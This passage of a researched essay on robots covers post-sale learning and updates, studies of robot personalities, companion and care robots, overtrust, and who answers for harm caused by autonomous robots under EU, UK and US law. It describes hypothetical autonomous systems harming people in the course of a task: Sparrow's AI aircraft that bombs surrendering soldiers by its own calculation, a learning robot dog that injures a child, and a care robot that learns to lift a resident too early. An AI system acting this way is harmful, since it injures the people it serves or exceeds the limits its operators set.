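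### Learning after the sale

Any test or calibration applies to the model as it was at the time. If the maker freezes the model, the results stay valid as long as conditions stay the same. But a robot with a frozen model will repeat the same mistake in the same situation, and its behaviour can still change without retraining if it stores notes about its user.

An update from the maker can correct or introduce a mistake in every robot at once. Waymo's school bus recall shows that even a correction for a known fault may not work. After an update, the maker has to repeat its tests and recalibrate the threshold at which a robot asks for help, because the new model may score the same options differently. The maker can limit the risk by updating a few robots first. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 faultless trips, which a single delivery robot would need 150 days to make.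 A group of 100 updated robots could make them in a day and a half, but the customers they serve would be taking part in the test.

A robot that learns on site can adapt to its particular home or workplace, and this no longer requires much data. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) claims that Google DeepMind's on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. But *HazardArena* found that training on safe tasks alone also makes a robot better at dangerous ones, so an owner who teaches a robot to pour juice may also be teaching it to pour bleach. The maker also has more to test, because 10,000 robots that each learn from their own household will have 10,000 different policies.

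A sensible compromise is to let a robot learn where the cups go and how its owner likes her shirts folded, while the maker locks its limits on speed, distance and permitted tasks. The maker would test updates before they reached the robot. This stops the robot from learning to exceed the limits that engineers can prove it obeys, though it doesn't prevent every semantic mistake.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will impose similar requirements from 20 January 2027. If a machine-learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot when someone approaches, the maker can't certify it without an assessment by an independent body. The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The maker has to set limits on the safety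 functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not learn settings that could create a hazard. The machine also has to record data about its safety decisions, which must remain available for a year after collection.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that its maker trained once and then froze. Makers can largely avoid the question by leaving safety functions to a conventional monitor and using the learned policy only for the work itself. This would be a good way to guard against collisions, but it would do little about the peanuts, because no conventional monitor can recognise that danger. The maker would still have to consider it in its general risk assessment. The requirement to define the robot's task will also be awkward for companies that advertise a robot that can do anything.

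## What robot personalities do to the people who use them

A robot can stay within every limit on its movements and still affect its owner by acting kind, rude or sad. Supporters of robot personalities think this influence makes robots easier to work with or their owners less lonely. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly in sessions of a few minutes or trials of a few weeks.

### Kind robots, rude robots and plain ones

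In *Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens and colleagues, 2025), 63 people played a drawing game with a humanoid robot. The player had 30 seconds to sketch an object, such as a pizza, while the robot commented on the drawing and tried to guess what it was. A language model generated the robot's speech. The robot was agreeable with 30 of the players and gave a thumbs-up when it guessed correctly. With the other 33, it made snide remarks and put its hand to its face when it guessed wrong.

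Players liked the agreeable robot much better, rating it 3.80 out of 5 compared with 2.48 for the rude one, and felt safer with it. But they reported no higher motivation on the researchers' questionnaire. Over 12 rounds, the agreeable robot recognised an average of 6.6 drawings and the rude one 6.4. Given the spread of the scores, the true effect of agreeableness could range from about 0.8 fewer correct guesses to 1.3 more, so a modest benefit is still possible. Both robots' guesses came from the same image-recognition network, so a personality could raise the score mainly by getting people to draw better.

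Becker and colleagues nevertheless suggest that agreeableness may improve performance, because players who rated the robot as more agreeable tended to score higher. But the players gave those ratings after the game, and the robot probably seemed nicer to them if it had recognised more of their drawings.

An agreeable manner affected trust more broadly than a careful or outgoing one in *Designing Empathetic Companions* (Nardelli, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2025). In the study, 28 people each had three five-minute conversations with Navel, a robot with an expressive face. The robot was agreeable or disagreeable, outgoing or reserved, and careful or careless, in various combinations. People rated the agreeable robot as more ethical, sincere, reliable and capable. A careful manner improved only the rating for capability, and an outgoing one improved none of the four. The effect of agreeableness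 on perceived capability is a little worrying, since a friendly chat gives people hardly any evidence of what a robot can do.

Neither experiment included a neutral robot, so it's unclear from their results whether kindness increased people's trust in and affection for the robot or rudeness reduced them. Hospitals need to know because they aren't offered rude robots and have to choose between friendly and plain ones.

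In *Existential Crisis* (Medgyesy, Galas and colleagues, 2025), twelve students answered a medical questionnaire from a small humanoid robot twice, once when it joked about their answers and once when it just asked the next question. They reported more interest in the joking version (4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and more enthusiasm (4.0 compared with 2.3), and most preferred it. One student disliked being called a potato, and some thought the jokes were unsuitable for a medical setting.

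The researchers ran no significance tests because they had so few participants. The students were also taking a course on social robots. The plain robot never acknowledged an answer, so some of the difference may come from ordinary courtesy, which a tool-like robot could also offer. The students gave the plain robot shorter answers, which might suit a busy doctor, but nobody checked which version collected more accurate information.

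### A robotic seal, switched on and off

The best test of whether robotic behaviour adds anything to an appealing object comes from dementia care. PARO is a robotic baby seal, about as heavy as a newborn, that responds to people by moving its flippers, opening and closing its eyes, and making seal noises. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The trial randomly assigned each home to PARO, PARO with its robotic features disabled, or usual care. Residents given either seal spent 15 minutes alone with it three times a week for ten weeks.

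Residents looked at the working robot seal considerably more than at the disabled one and talked to it slightly more. Over the ten weeks, however, it did not improve their mood or calm their agitation significantly more than the disabled seal did. In video recordings, the working seal slightly increased pleasure and reduced agitation compared with usual care. Care staff who rated agitation by questionnaire reported no difference between the groups, though many left the form incomplete.

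The average pleasure scores show how the effect changed. A positive score means that residents showed pleasure for longer during a 15-minute period than during the 15 minutes before it. By week 15, the sessions had been over for five weeks.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 | Week 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working PARO | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Disabled PARO | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Usual care | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

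In the first week, the working robot clearly gave more pleasure than the disabled one, but by the fifth week the difference was no longer statistically significant. Moyle and colleagues suspect that novelty explained the early difference, and they advise care homes with little money that a soft toy may work well. The toy in their study had PARO's weight and fur, though, so an ordinary stuffed animal might do worse. A few residents also became angry, in some cases because somebody had taken the seal away.

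Giving residents more time with the PARO robot may ease the burden on their caregivers. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) compared one hour-long session a week with three in six Japanese group homes. After a month, the caregivers' burden had fallen by 3.3 points more with three sessions, but the difference in the severity of residents' symptoms was not significant. The trial had no group without the robot, and the homes with three sessions started with a much lower caregiver burden. The pandemic also ended the trial after 85 of a planned 147 people. One of the researchers works at the institute that developed PARO.

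Combining trials hasn't produced a clearer answer. An earlier review, *How do "robopets" impact the health and well‐being of residents*, pooled two PARO trials and found that the robot reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, pooled four trials of care robots and also arrived at 0.32, but their more cautious statistical method gave a wider interval, from a slight worsening (−0.07) to a substantial improvement (0.71).

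Kim and Jeon reviewed 34 trials with 2,476 participants, including children and older people. Of the seven outcomes they analysed, only a general measure of neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly, and that result disappeared in five of the six cases where they left out a single trial. They conclude that the evidence "does not yet support routine clinical adoption of care robots". The evidence is uncertain, and some of the robots may well help some patients.

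### Does a companion robot make people less lonely?

New York State's Office for the Aging has given older people ElliQ, a tabletop robot that starts conversations, suggests activities and reminds them to drink water. The agency's acting director told Fortune (2023) that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. The Robot Report mistook this share of users for the size of the effect, claiming that ElliQ had reduced loneliness "by 95%".

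Suppose 100 users all start with a score of 50 on a loneliness scale that runs from 20 to 80. If 95 of them improve by one point, 95% have become less lonely, but the average score has fallen by less than 2%.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement ElliQ caused. According to Tilacum's *AI Companions and Elder Loneliness*, an article on a little-known website, every participant in the pilot received the robot, so there was no control group. People may accept a robot when they feel especially lonely, and many would feel somewhat better a few months later without one. They may also want to please the agency that gave it to them. Users interacted with ElliQ about 34 times a day on average, which is good evidence that they found it engaging.

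A Japanese trial had a control group but tested a different kind of machine. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 lonely people who lived alone, of whom 68 (average age 82) completed the study. Half kept a small talking robot called BOCCO emo at home for four weeks. Their loneliness fell by 3.7 points on the same 20-to-80 scale, compared with 0.6 points for people who received nothing. The difference of 3.1 points is statistically significant but less than half the seven points the researchers had assumed would be meaningful when they planned the trial.

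People wrote most of BOCCO emo's conversation. When a participant spoke to the robot, a trained operator composed a sympathetic reply, at any hour, and the robot read it out. Relatives could send messages in the same way. The trial is therefore good evidence that lonely people benefit from kind attention delivered through a robot, but it provides little evidence about what a language model would achieve. A control group that talked to the same operators by telephone would have shown whether the robot itself helped.

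There is less evidence that robots that generate their own replies reduce loneliness. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Digital bridges to social connection*, found a large average reduction in loneliness with robotic pets (1.17 standard deviations) but almost none with conversational robots (0.08). Each figure comes from only two trials and has a wide interval. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in those with an AI care robot than in those without one. In another study it describes, of a talking doll called Hyodol, reductions in loneliness were not statistically significant.

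Companion robots are unlikely to help people who aren't lonely. Rebola and Malle (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults’ Acceptance of Robot Companions*, followed 19 older people who had an inexpensive robotic pet for six months. The participants reported little loneliness at the start, and it didn't fall during the study.

However, another meta-analysis, *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, suggests in exploratory comparisons that robots reduce loneliness somewhat more than conversational programs without a body. According to the analysis, it is unclear which features create a sense of companionship. If it comes mostly from a robot's warmth and weight, a maker could leave out the elaborate personality with little loss of benefit.

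### Following a robot that gets lost

Someone who likes a robot may also believe it when it is wrong. The best-known experiment on excessive trust in robots is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech. A robot with lights, pointing arms and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each of 26 people to a meeting room, making an obvious mistake on the way for half of them. When smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded, all 26 went where the robot pointed, towards an unfamiliar exit, instead of leaving through the door they had used to enter.

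Only 13 of those people had seen the robot make a mistake. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after such a mistake, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it. The participants may also have trusted the university not to lead them into danger. But in a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

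Robinette's group got a different result in a virtual maze experiment published in 2017. People whom the robot had guided badly trusted it much less afterwards, and their trust closely matched whether they chose to use it again. People on a computer have time to think about the robot's mistake, while people in a smoky corridor have to leave quickly and may assume that an official-looking machine has information they don't. Both experiments are old, and neither involved a robot that talks like a friend.

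People overtrusted the evacuation robot even though it had no personality, so overtrust doesn't require friendliness. An official label and an emergency were apparently enough, much as automation bias can lead people to accept a plain computer's advice. A personality might still make overtrust worse. People who talked to Navel rated the agreeable version as more capable, but they never had to act on its advice.

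A better experiment would have a friendly robot and a plain one give the same wrong reminder about a dummy pill, then count how many people checked the packet. It would need to run for several weeks, because after 50 correct reminders from a robot she likes, an owner has both its record and her liking for it as reasons to believe the next one.

### Is it a deception?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that people can benefit greatly from a robot pet only if they deceive themselves about their relationship with it. *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), which he wrote with Linda Sparrow, extended the argument to the care of older people. They argued that people want others to really care about them, and that a comforting illusion doesn't satisfy that desire. They considered it unethical to replace real social contact with a robot's imitation, even if the person feels happier.

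Sherry Turkle calls social robots a cheating technology. In her 2012 talk *Connected, but Alone?*, she gave the example of a woman who had lost a child and was confiding in a robotic seal, which seemed to look into her eyes and follow what she said. Many people found the scene touching, but Turkle was disturbed that the woman was trying to make sense of her life with a machine that had no experience of living.

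Defenders of companion robots reply that people can enjoy a performance without being fooled by it, as they do with fiction. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* reports that users of Hyodol called the doll a "grandchild". They presumably knew that it was not really one.

This reply is convincing for people who understand the robot and can stop using it whenever they like. It is weaker for a companion that is always present, because a play ends and its audience goes home to other people. The same meta-analysis describes a study of a voice assistant in which lonelier people were more likely to greet the device as they would a person, and the people who greeted it this way were less lonely later. The link suggests that the people who gain most from a companion may also be the ones who treat it most like a person, though it doesn't prove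 that anyone held a false belief. A maker would have a commercial reason to encourage people to treat a companion this way.

People with advanced dementia may be unable to understand the performance. A plain soft toy avoids some of the difficulty because it doesn't simulate responses, and the Australian trial suggests that it may improve mood about as well. But a resident may also mistake the toy for a living animal, and if she is calm and happy with it, repeatedly correcting her would be cruel.

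The Sparrows' other objection is economic, and it would stand even if users understood the robots better. They expected that care homes under financial pressure would use robots to reduce the time people spend with residents. Moyle and colleagues advise homes to bring out PARO when staff are busy or when a resident may benefit from its comfort, but not to use it to replace staff time. Kim and Jeon also recommend robots as a supplement to human care. Managers don't have to follow this advice, but an inspector could check whether they do by comparing residents' hours with staff and visitors before and after the robots arrive. This would be a more useful test than asking whether the robots are deceptive.

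### When the maker closes

Even owners who fully understand their robot can lose it when its maker closes. Moxie was a small talking robot that the American company Embodied sold for about $800 to help children practise social skills. It needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn from a funding round. It warned customers that the robots would soon stop working and that most buyers wouldn't get refunds. Parents posted videos of children crying as they learned that Moxie was going away, and the company provided a letter to help families explain the news.

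Embodied later offered software that let owners run Moxie from their own computers. This was decent of a failing company, but it mainly helped families with some technical skill.

Children also lose pets, and many parents think they learn something from it. Losing a robot is different because it can stop working when an investor changes his mind, and every robot of the same model can stop in the same week. A maker could reduce the risk by designing the robot to hold simple conversations without an internet connection, or by depositing its server software with a third party that would release it if the company failed. Either measure costs money while the company is healthy, and buyers can't easily tell in the shop which robots would keep working if their maker failed.

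A company can also take a companion away without closing, by raising the subscription price or replacing the language model with one that has a different manner. The more attached a family has become, the more it will pay to keep the robot as it was. The British EPSRC principles warned of this kind of pressure in 2010.

### Laws written for chatbots

Governments have begun to regulate artificial companions, mostly in response to chatbots on phones and computers. Whether the rules cover robots depends on their definitions.

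China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. As the date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 applied to services that simulate a human personality and interact with the public emotionally through text, images, sound or video. That definition would cover a talking robot because of the service it provides, regardless of its body. The draft required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to give notice before withdrawing a service. It also prohibited services that imitate an older user's relatives. Owners could still call their robots grandchildren, even if such a rule stopped companies from scripting robots to act that way.

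New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. The law defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition doesn't exclude robots, so one like ElliQ would probably be covered if it does all three.

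California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, covers systems that converse in ordinary language and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A company that sells a robot as a friend could hardly claim that exemption. Also in January 2026, Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote the law, introduced a bill for a four-year ban on selling toys that contain companion chatbots. The ban would apply to products like Moxie.

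Reminders that a companion isn't human make more sense for a chatbot than for a plastic robot with wheels, whose owner can see it's a machine. She is more likely to be wrong about whether it understands her, whether it will notice if she falls, and who can read what she tells it, so a useful disclosure would answer those questions.

The American definitions also depend on conversation, so they leave out PARO, which only makes animal noises. Yet the bomb-disposal teams held funerals for machines that couldn't speak, and in the few trials on loneliness, robotic pets had a larger effect than talking robots.

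## Who answers for what an autonomous robot does

The new laws on artificial companions give companies duties that apply before anyone is hurt. They mostly leave open who is responsible after someone is hurt, so the care-robot company in Nyholm's example could point to its small print. Responsibility is easier to assign for a kettle, where the maker is responsible if the handle comes off and the owner is responsible if she leaves it within a child's reach. It is harder to justify holding the maker or the owner responsible when a robot chooses its own actions, and harder still if it learned how to choose them after it left the factory.

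### A machine that nobody controls

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He started from the principle that it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. An operating manual transfers control from maker to user because it describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

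A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog that adjusts its gait to save its battery. It learns that galloping uses less power, gallops around the flat and injures a child. The parents only switched it on, and nobody at the company programmed it to gallop. Matthias thought such errors were unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error. In his view, society could either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for blame.

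The argument applies to fewer robots than it seems to, because many makers now train a policy once and freeze it, so they can at least test what they sell. The galloping dog's designers also controlled a good deal, since they made battery life a goal, let the dog change its gait and set no indoor speed limit. They could have expected it to try odd gaits, even if they couldn't have predicted this one.

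Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, but he treated this as a separate point. He also thought statistics didn't help, since knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that the next one will. But people often blame each other for taking risks. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, and that doesn't excuse him. Selling or using an unpredictable machine is also a choice, and people can deserve blame for it even if they had no control over what the machine did.

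### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the gap in a four-premise argument against a class of weapons. In his example, an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, without any malfunction. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

1. Nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can answer for the deaths in it.
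2. The programmers can't answer for these deaths, because they could neither predict nor control the machine's choice.
3. The commander can't, because the machine chose its own target.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.

He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

The first premise allows exceptions. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. A weapon that did so once in 10,000 attacks might meet his standard.

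He gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong target, the buyer accepted that risk. This moves the responsibility to the buyer but doesn't remove it. He also compares programmers with parents, who don't answer for what their children do after leaving home. But programmers, unlike parents, set the weapon's goals, test it in simulation and sell copies to an air force. Bryson's point that people design and own robots applies here.

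The third premise matters most. Sparrow agrees that a commander answers for artillery shells that land off target, because whoever orders the shelling accepts that risk. He thinks this rule becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. His view is persuasive if the commander is charged with murdering prisoners and had good evidence that the weapon would spare them, but much less so if the charge is recklessness and the commander launched a weapon that nobody had tested against surrendering troops.

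Sparrow compares these machines with child soldiers, who make choices but aren't fully responsible for them. The comparison arguably weakens his case. Under international criminal law, using children under 15 to fight is itself a war crime, and the adults who send them are responsible for that crime whatever the children go on to do.

The fourth premise is hard to dispute for any existing robot. Sparrow argues that punishment requires a kind of suffering that could move us to sympathy or remorse. An army can dismantle or retrain a weapon, but this is disposal or repair rather than punishment. He adds that if a machine could suffer in this way, armies would have to mourn it as they would a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

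The argument therefore works best against a weapon with reasons of its own, which doesn't exist yet. Sparrow himself thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. This suits the way armies work, since one officer sets the requirements, another approves the weapon and a third launches it. But each may blame the other two, which the tracing condition for meaningful human control is meant to prevent.

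### Paying without blame

A company can also agree in advance to pay for harm, whether or not anyone deserves blame. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself.

Suppose 10,000 care robots cause five serious injuries a year, and each injury costs €200,000 in compensation. That comes to €1 million a year, or €100 per robot, which the maker can add to the annual subscription. Every injured person gets paid, and nobody has to prove who was careless.

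Compensation alone may not make robots safe enough, however. If a better sensor halved injuries, it would save the maker €50 per robot each year. A maker that cared only about compensation would fit the sensor if it cost €30 a year but not if it cost €80, even though it would prevent five broken hips every two years. Regulators and public blame are still useful because they can make a company do more than the compensation bill would justify.

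Some harms are accidents. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society shares the loss through taxes or insurance. But a company has an interest in calling its robot's mistake an accident, so investigators should conclude that it was one only after examining the design, the tests and the logs.

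### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worried that people would blame the wrong person rather than nobody. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her metaphor, the operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. They had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters. The press nevertheless blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

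In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but nobody had yet replaced this aircraft's.

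Elish acknowledges that both crews made real mistakes. Two famous accidents also don't show how often operators take too much of the blame. She gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed unfairly just after a dramatic accident, before anyone has read the logs.

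The Tempe safety driver, who had been watching a video, was convicted, while Uber faced no charges. Remote workers who answer robots' questions are in a similar position. It is easy to blame the worker who misjudged the school bus in Austin, but harder to blame any one person for the decision to let a single answer override the car's caution.

### One injury, three robots

Suppose a care home uses a robot to help residents out of their chairs. Nine days after the maker sends an update, the robot lifts a resident before her feet are flat on the floor, and she falls and breaks her hip.

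In the first version of the case, the robot is a tool that lifts only while a carer holds down a button. The update has cut the time the motor takes to reach full speed from two seconds to half a second. The carer sees a foot slip and lets go after one second, which would have been soon enough before the update.

In the second version, the robot has bounded autonomy. It lifts residents by itself, with limited force, and only when its camera detects both feet on the floor. The update replaced the software that recognises feet, and the new software classified an empty slipper as a foot.

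In the third version, the robot learns on site how to time each resident's lifts. The update gave more weight to finishing quickly, and the robot gradually learned to start this resident's lifts earlier. The resident has trouble speaking and never complained.

| Design | What the maker knew | What the staff knew | What could have prevented the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The motor now started faster | Nothing, unless the maker told them | A slower start, or a warning and retraining |
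| Bounded autonomy | It had not tested the new software with loose slippers | Residents wore loose slippers | A wider test, or a pressure sensor in the footrest |
| On-site learning | The robot now put more weight on speed | This resident couldn't complain | A fixed rule that both feet must be down |

The carer with the button had the least knowledge and the least time, but a manager would probably question her first. With the bounded robot, the log would record which software was running, what the camera detected and that the force stayed within its limit, so an investigator could quickly find the fault. If the maker had tested 1,500 lifts without a fall, it could be confident only that the failure rate was below about one in 500. At that rate, a home that does 240 lifts a day could still have a fall about every two days, so the maker was wrong to send the update to every home at once.

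The learning robot comes closest to the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because nobody knew both that the robot gave more weight to speed and that this resident couldn't object. But the maker chose to let the robot learn when to lift without a fixed rule about feet. The maker may deserve blame for that choice, even though it could not have foreseen this particular fall.

### Europe's answer

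The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) could let the resident claim compensation from the maker in all three versions without proving that the maker was careless. She would have to show that the robot was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect injured her. A court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose legally required evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

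The directive treats software as a product. A maker can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software under the maker's control, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that can still send updates counts as keeping control. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. According to the preamble in a Council of the European Union text, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The maker therefore bears the risk of the same unpredictability that excused it in 2004.

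These rules also give some protection against moral crumple zones. A carer's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the resident, although national law may let the maker recover part of the compensation from the care home. The maker can't use contract terms to exclude its liability.

Makers of learning robots could still have one defence, which Izquierdo Grau, in *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, calls the defence for development risks. A maker isn't liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence would fail for the slipper, because a test with a slipper would have revealed the fault. The maker of the learning robot might argue that no test could have shown what habit it would form with one resident. The preamble suggests this argument should fail, but courts will have to decide, and member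 states may remove the defence for some products. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so an executive who missed a meeting because a learning lift stranded him would get nothing under it.

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It originally said "after 9 December", while the old law covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May. Each member state also has to write the rules into national law. According to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so as of August 2026, and eight others had published bills. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports warnings from business leaders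 and lawyers that differences between national rules could increase litigation.

### Cars without drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with road offences as well as compensation. Every vehicle the government authorises as self-driving must have a company that answers to the regulator for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car behaves. She loses this immunity if the car asks her to take over with enough notice and she doesn't. A moral crumple zone could reappear during that handover, so much depends on how much notice regulators consider enough. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Most of the 2024 Act still depends on detailed regulations, and the government has said it aims to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

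In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California law has let officers issue the company a notice of noncompliance instead of a ticket. The notice goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars. A company with thousands of taxis has more reason to worry about its permit than about a traffic ticket.

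Both systems work because a regulator already decides which companies may put driverless cars on the road. A care home's robot has no comparable permit that an inspector could suspend after a fall.

### Commanders

The law of war has long held commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, commanders must prevent breaches by their subordinates. They can be guilty if they had information that a subordinate was about to commit a breach and didn't take every feasible step to stop it.

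The doctrine of command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly because it covers crimes by subordinates, and a weapon isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would usually have to prove the commander's own guilt, for example by showing that they intended an unlawful attack. A commander who honestly relied on a well-tested weapon might not be guilty of any crime. Compensation is a poor substitute for prosecution, because the families of civilians killed abroad seldom have a court where they can claim it.

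Even when a person approves the target, the standard for judging that person is unclear. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, imagines an officer with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI model has recommended. According to the article, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set a standard for judging the officer. One proposal is for the operator to state the model, its confidence and the source of its data aloud, and for the commander to acknowledge each before authorising the strike. The article also raises the question of whether an updated model needs a new legal review, a problem similar to the care home's.

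Such a procedure would leave a good record of who approved the strike but would not give the officer time to check whether the model was right. The record could therefore make it easier to blame someone who had little real control.

### What limits change

Writing limits for a robot requires someone to decide, before it hurts anyone, what it may do. If the robot breaks a limit, investigators can ask why the safeguard failed. If it causes harm within its limits, they can ask who judged those limits sufficient and on what evidence. Limits therefore close the gap in responsibility for harm that a competent designer could have foreseen and ruled out, including many cases in which nobody could have predicted the robot's exact movement.

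Limits and logs don't close the responsibility gap when everyone took reasonable care and the harm was still a surprise. They only make it easier to trace the injury to an honest mistake, or to no mistake at all. That is tolerable for a care robot if the maker or an insurer has to pay. It is harder to accept for a weapon, because Sparrow wanted a person to answer for each death, and a careful commander can do so only in a weak sense. Limits on area, time and targets make such deaths rarer, but they don't make the commander any more answerable for those that still occur.

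A maker can also write limits on a robot's use to protect itself. If the manual restricts the robot to dry floors, the company may blame a tired carer who used it beside a spill. She has some protection under European law, because the directive's preamble includes predictable lapses of concentration in a product's foreseeable use. A maker that knows care homes have wet floors and tired staff would be safer fitting a sensor than adding a restriction to the manual.
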